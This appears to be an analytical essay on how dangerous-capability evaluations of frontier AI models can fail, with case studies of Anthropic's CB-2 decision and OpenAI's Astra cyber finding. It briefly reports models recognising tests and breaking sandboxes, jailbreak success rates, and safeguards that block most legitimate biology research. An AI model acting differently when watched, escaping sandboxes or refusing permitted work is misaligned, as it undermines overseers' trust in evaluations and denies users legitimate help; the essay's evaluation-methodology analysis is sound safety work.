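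Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous capability, and that a system without it would fail the proxy task 95 per cent of the time. If a system with the capability would fail only 2 per cent of the time, as a skilled person might, a failure lowers the probability of the capability to 0.5 per cent. If it would fail 40 per cent of the time because its abilities are uneven, a failure lowers the probability only to 9.5 per cent.

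Nobody knows the real figure for any current model and proxy. The reviewers of DeepMind's case likewise make the general point that what matters is how strongly a failure supports the claim of inability. Two of them tried to weigh the evidence formally. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the results weren't directly useful.

A proxy can also be harder than the real task, even for people. Novices with only the internet did very badly on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet more than half of a similar group learned to grow cells in the laboratory trial. A system can fail a proxy before it reaches the part that tests the capability in question, as when a model got stuck in the office network of AISI's simulated industrial attack.

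Goemans and colleagues reply that developers have to justify each proxy, for instance by testing people of known skill on it or asking experts how well it predicts real proficiency. They also warn that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on, because the company wants to release the model. They suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more formal check. Researchers would measure how similar tasks are and rely on a proxy only if it predicts results on similar enough tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data. This would expose useless proxies, but the suggested standard is low. An R² of 0.25 reduces the typical error of a prediction by only 13 per cent compared with guessing the average. The dangerous task must also stay out of the data, so researchers still have to assume that the relationship extends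 to it.

### Better settings and more attempts

For the strictest tests, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to improve the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that helps it work through many steps, and train it further on relevant examples. Evaluators should continue until the remaining failures look genuine and more effort helps little. Even then, a government with a private collection of software flaws might train the model better than the evaluators could.

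Settings alone can greatly change a score. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness handled the model's memory. Memory matters a lot in these games, so the gain may be unusually large. But a tester who had concluded from the lower score that the model lacked a capability would have been judging the harness as much as the model.

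The reviewers of DeepMind's case couldn't tell whether its claim covered only the language model or also the tools, long-term memory and other software around the model. If the claim covered only the model, the case doesn't show what the same model could do with better tools.

The number of attempts matters too. If a system fails all of 10 independent runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is about 26 per cent, because a system with that rate would fail all 10 runs one time in 20. The rule of three gives 30 per cent, but it is only a rough guide for so few runs. The last column below shows what an attacker could achieve with 100 independent attempts if the true rate were at the upper limit.

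| Runs, all failures | 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |

A system that fails all 300 test attempts could still have a success rate high enough that an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed. The true rate could also be zero. A tester can learn more from how far each attempt got, since a system that always stops at the first step is less worrying than one that regularly reaches the last.

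Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models stated that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did.

### How long a failure stays informative

Google DeepMind allows for progress between tests by setting *alert thresholds* below the dangerous level. According to *Lessons from External Review*, if a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level. The reviewers object that some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to improve abilities whose absence it relies on.

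The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level therefore has to be larger than the progress models make between tests, which is hard to predict. When AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks models can complete from eight months to 4.7, the expected growth over six months rose from a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. The next models exceeded even the new estimate, so a gap based on the first one would have been too small.

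Review also takes time. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's case. If METR's time horizons for software tasks double every four months, they grow by about two thirds in three months. A thorough review may therefore reach a sound conclusion about a model when people most need to know about a newer one.

### Anthropic and novel weapons

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

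Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains the decision about CB-2 by comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. If the decision about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the one about Opus 5.5 is probably wrong too.

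The reasoning also differs from the template's rule-out argument, because Anthropic no longer relies mainly on failures at easy proxies. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the evaluation of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model had reached the top of the scale on many concrete tests. It adds that, since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Once a model passes the easier tests, evaluators can't argue from failures on them and have to look for weaknesses in work much closer to the harm.

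A model's weakness prevents harm only if its users can't make up for it. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which might do the parts that the model does badly themselves. Anthropic can answer that the threshold is about replacing rare experts, so it doesn't cover a team that already has them. That answer is consistent, but it means that a model could stay below CB-2 and still speed up such a team's work.

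The wording of the threshold therefore matters. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer definition requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold, since a model can help a team greatly without being able to replace its best scientist.

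Anthropic has described these decisions as difficult. In June, it concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model hadn't reached CB-2, but called this finding much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In an independent review of the later decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

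Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts worked with the model for up to 16 hours on stand-in problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the experts' reports would have taken 15 working days to produce without the model's help. The equivalent estimate for reports produced with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

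However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were and to misjudge which technical details mattered. The exercise is therefore evidence that the model greatly speeds up the production of plans, but not that the plans would work. The teams also reported serious problems with the software, which Anthropic says weren't necessarily due to the model's abilities. So some of the low scores may reflect poor elicitation, and better software could raise them without a new model.

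thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that it hasn't said which higher number would have led to the opposite one. The complaint is fair. If Anthropic had named a feasibility score in advance, outsiders could check whether the model had reached it. Without one, Anthropic can judge each slightly better model to be slightly short of the threshold.

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI had to decide whether its model Astra had reached the level it calls *Critical* in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

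On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had these abilities, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, rather than wait for a firm answer. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as the first model to reach that level.

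OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

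Exploiting a previously unknown flaw is very strong evidence of ability, because the model can't have memorized it. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes full attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts guided the model during their assessments. The decision therefore rests on a quick-probe argument, which infers success on many targets from success on a few very hard ones.

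| | Opus 5.5 and CB-2 | Astra and Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Not reached | At first not ruled out, then reached |
| Main evidence | Weaknesses that it shares with Mythos 5.1 | New flaws found and used in well-protected software |
| Step without direct evidence | That a team couldn't work around the weaknesses | That the success extends to many other systems |
| Cost if the decision is wrong | Safeguards may be too weak | Unnecessary delay and restrictions |

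The last row is a good reason to require less evidence to declare a dangerous capability present than to declare it absent. Anthropic reduced the harm a mistake could do by giving Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, its most capable generally available models. The finding on CB-2 would have mattered more if Anthropic had used it to justify weaker protection.

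Constantin reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical threshold. OpenAI said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now has to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release.

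OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A value of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ.

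A threshold based on perplexity would apply to a model because of its general level of capability, even if nobody had yet shown that it could do anything harmful, so regulators wouldn't need to find the right proxy for every danger. But perplexity can't reveal an unusual strength in one area, and two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they do with tools. Regulators could use the threshold to decide when to look more closely, but they would still need to test particular abilities.

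### Which remedies help

Using several proxies helps if a capable system would fail them for different reasons. In the earlier illustration, a system with the dangerous capability fails a proxy 40 per cent of the time, and one failure leaves a 9.5 per cent chance that the capability is present. Three independent failures reduce this to 1.8 per cent, and four to 0.8 per cent. If a weakness in reading images causes all the failures, the chance stays close to 9.5 per cent even if the testers add more proxies. They should therefore vary the demands that are incidental to the capability, for example by giving one task as text and another as pictures, and by using different tools.

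Safety margins can allow for both poor elicitation and later progress. Suppose causing a harm is about as difficult as a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours. Suppose also that better tools could double the length of task a model can complete, and that progress could multiply it by another 2.4 before the next test. A tester can then rule out the harm only if the model's measured limit is below about 8 hours. The margin should be wider if the limit is a METR-style time horizon, because a model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length and an attacker may need only one success.

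Leading models now have time horizons of about a working week on software tasks. With a margin like this, a developer could no longer rule out a 40-hour software attack. The method is working as it should here, because a developer needs to know when it can no longer support a claim of inability. Goemans and colleagues similarly recommend conservative thresholds, so that a moderate improvement after release doesn't immediately make a model dangerous.

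Developers can also assume that a model has the capability until they have good evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI has said it plans and evaluates as though each new model could reach *High* cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical. Anthropic reasoned the same way when it applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

Whether to presume that a model has a capability depends on the costs of the harm and the safeguards. If the harm would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model could cause the harm is above 1 per cent. In the illustration, the model would have to fail four independent proxy tests to bring that chance below 1 per cent. If a proxy test distinguished between AI systems with and without the capability as reliably as it does between people, one failure would be enough.

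The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Fable models block most biology research tasks as well as high-risk cybersecurity work, and pass the blocked requests to weaker models. Some of this blocking is avoidable. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust.

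A developer that presumes the capability is present still needs evidence, because it has to show that its safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's own refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, but a claim that safeguards will hold depends on a sample of tests, as a claim of inability does.

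When test results go out of date, the only remedy is to test again. Evaluators should retest on a schedule and also when something relevant changes, such as a large improvement on a related task or a new way of running the model, because a new tool or harness can make an old model more capable between scheduled tests. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that every safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. If a developer published that condition with its decision, others could also notice when the decision no longer held.
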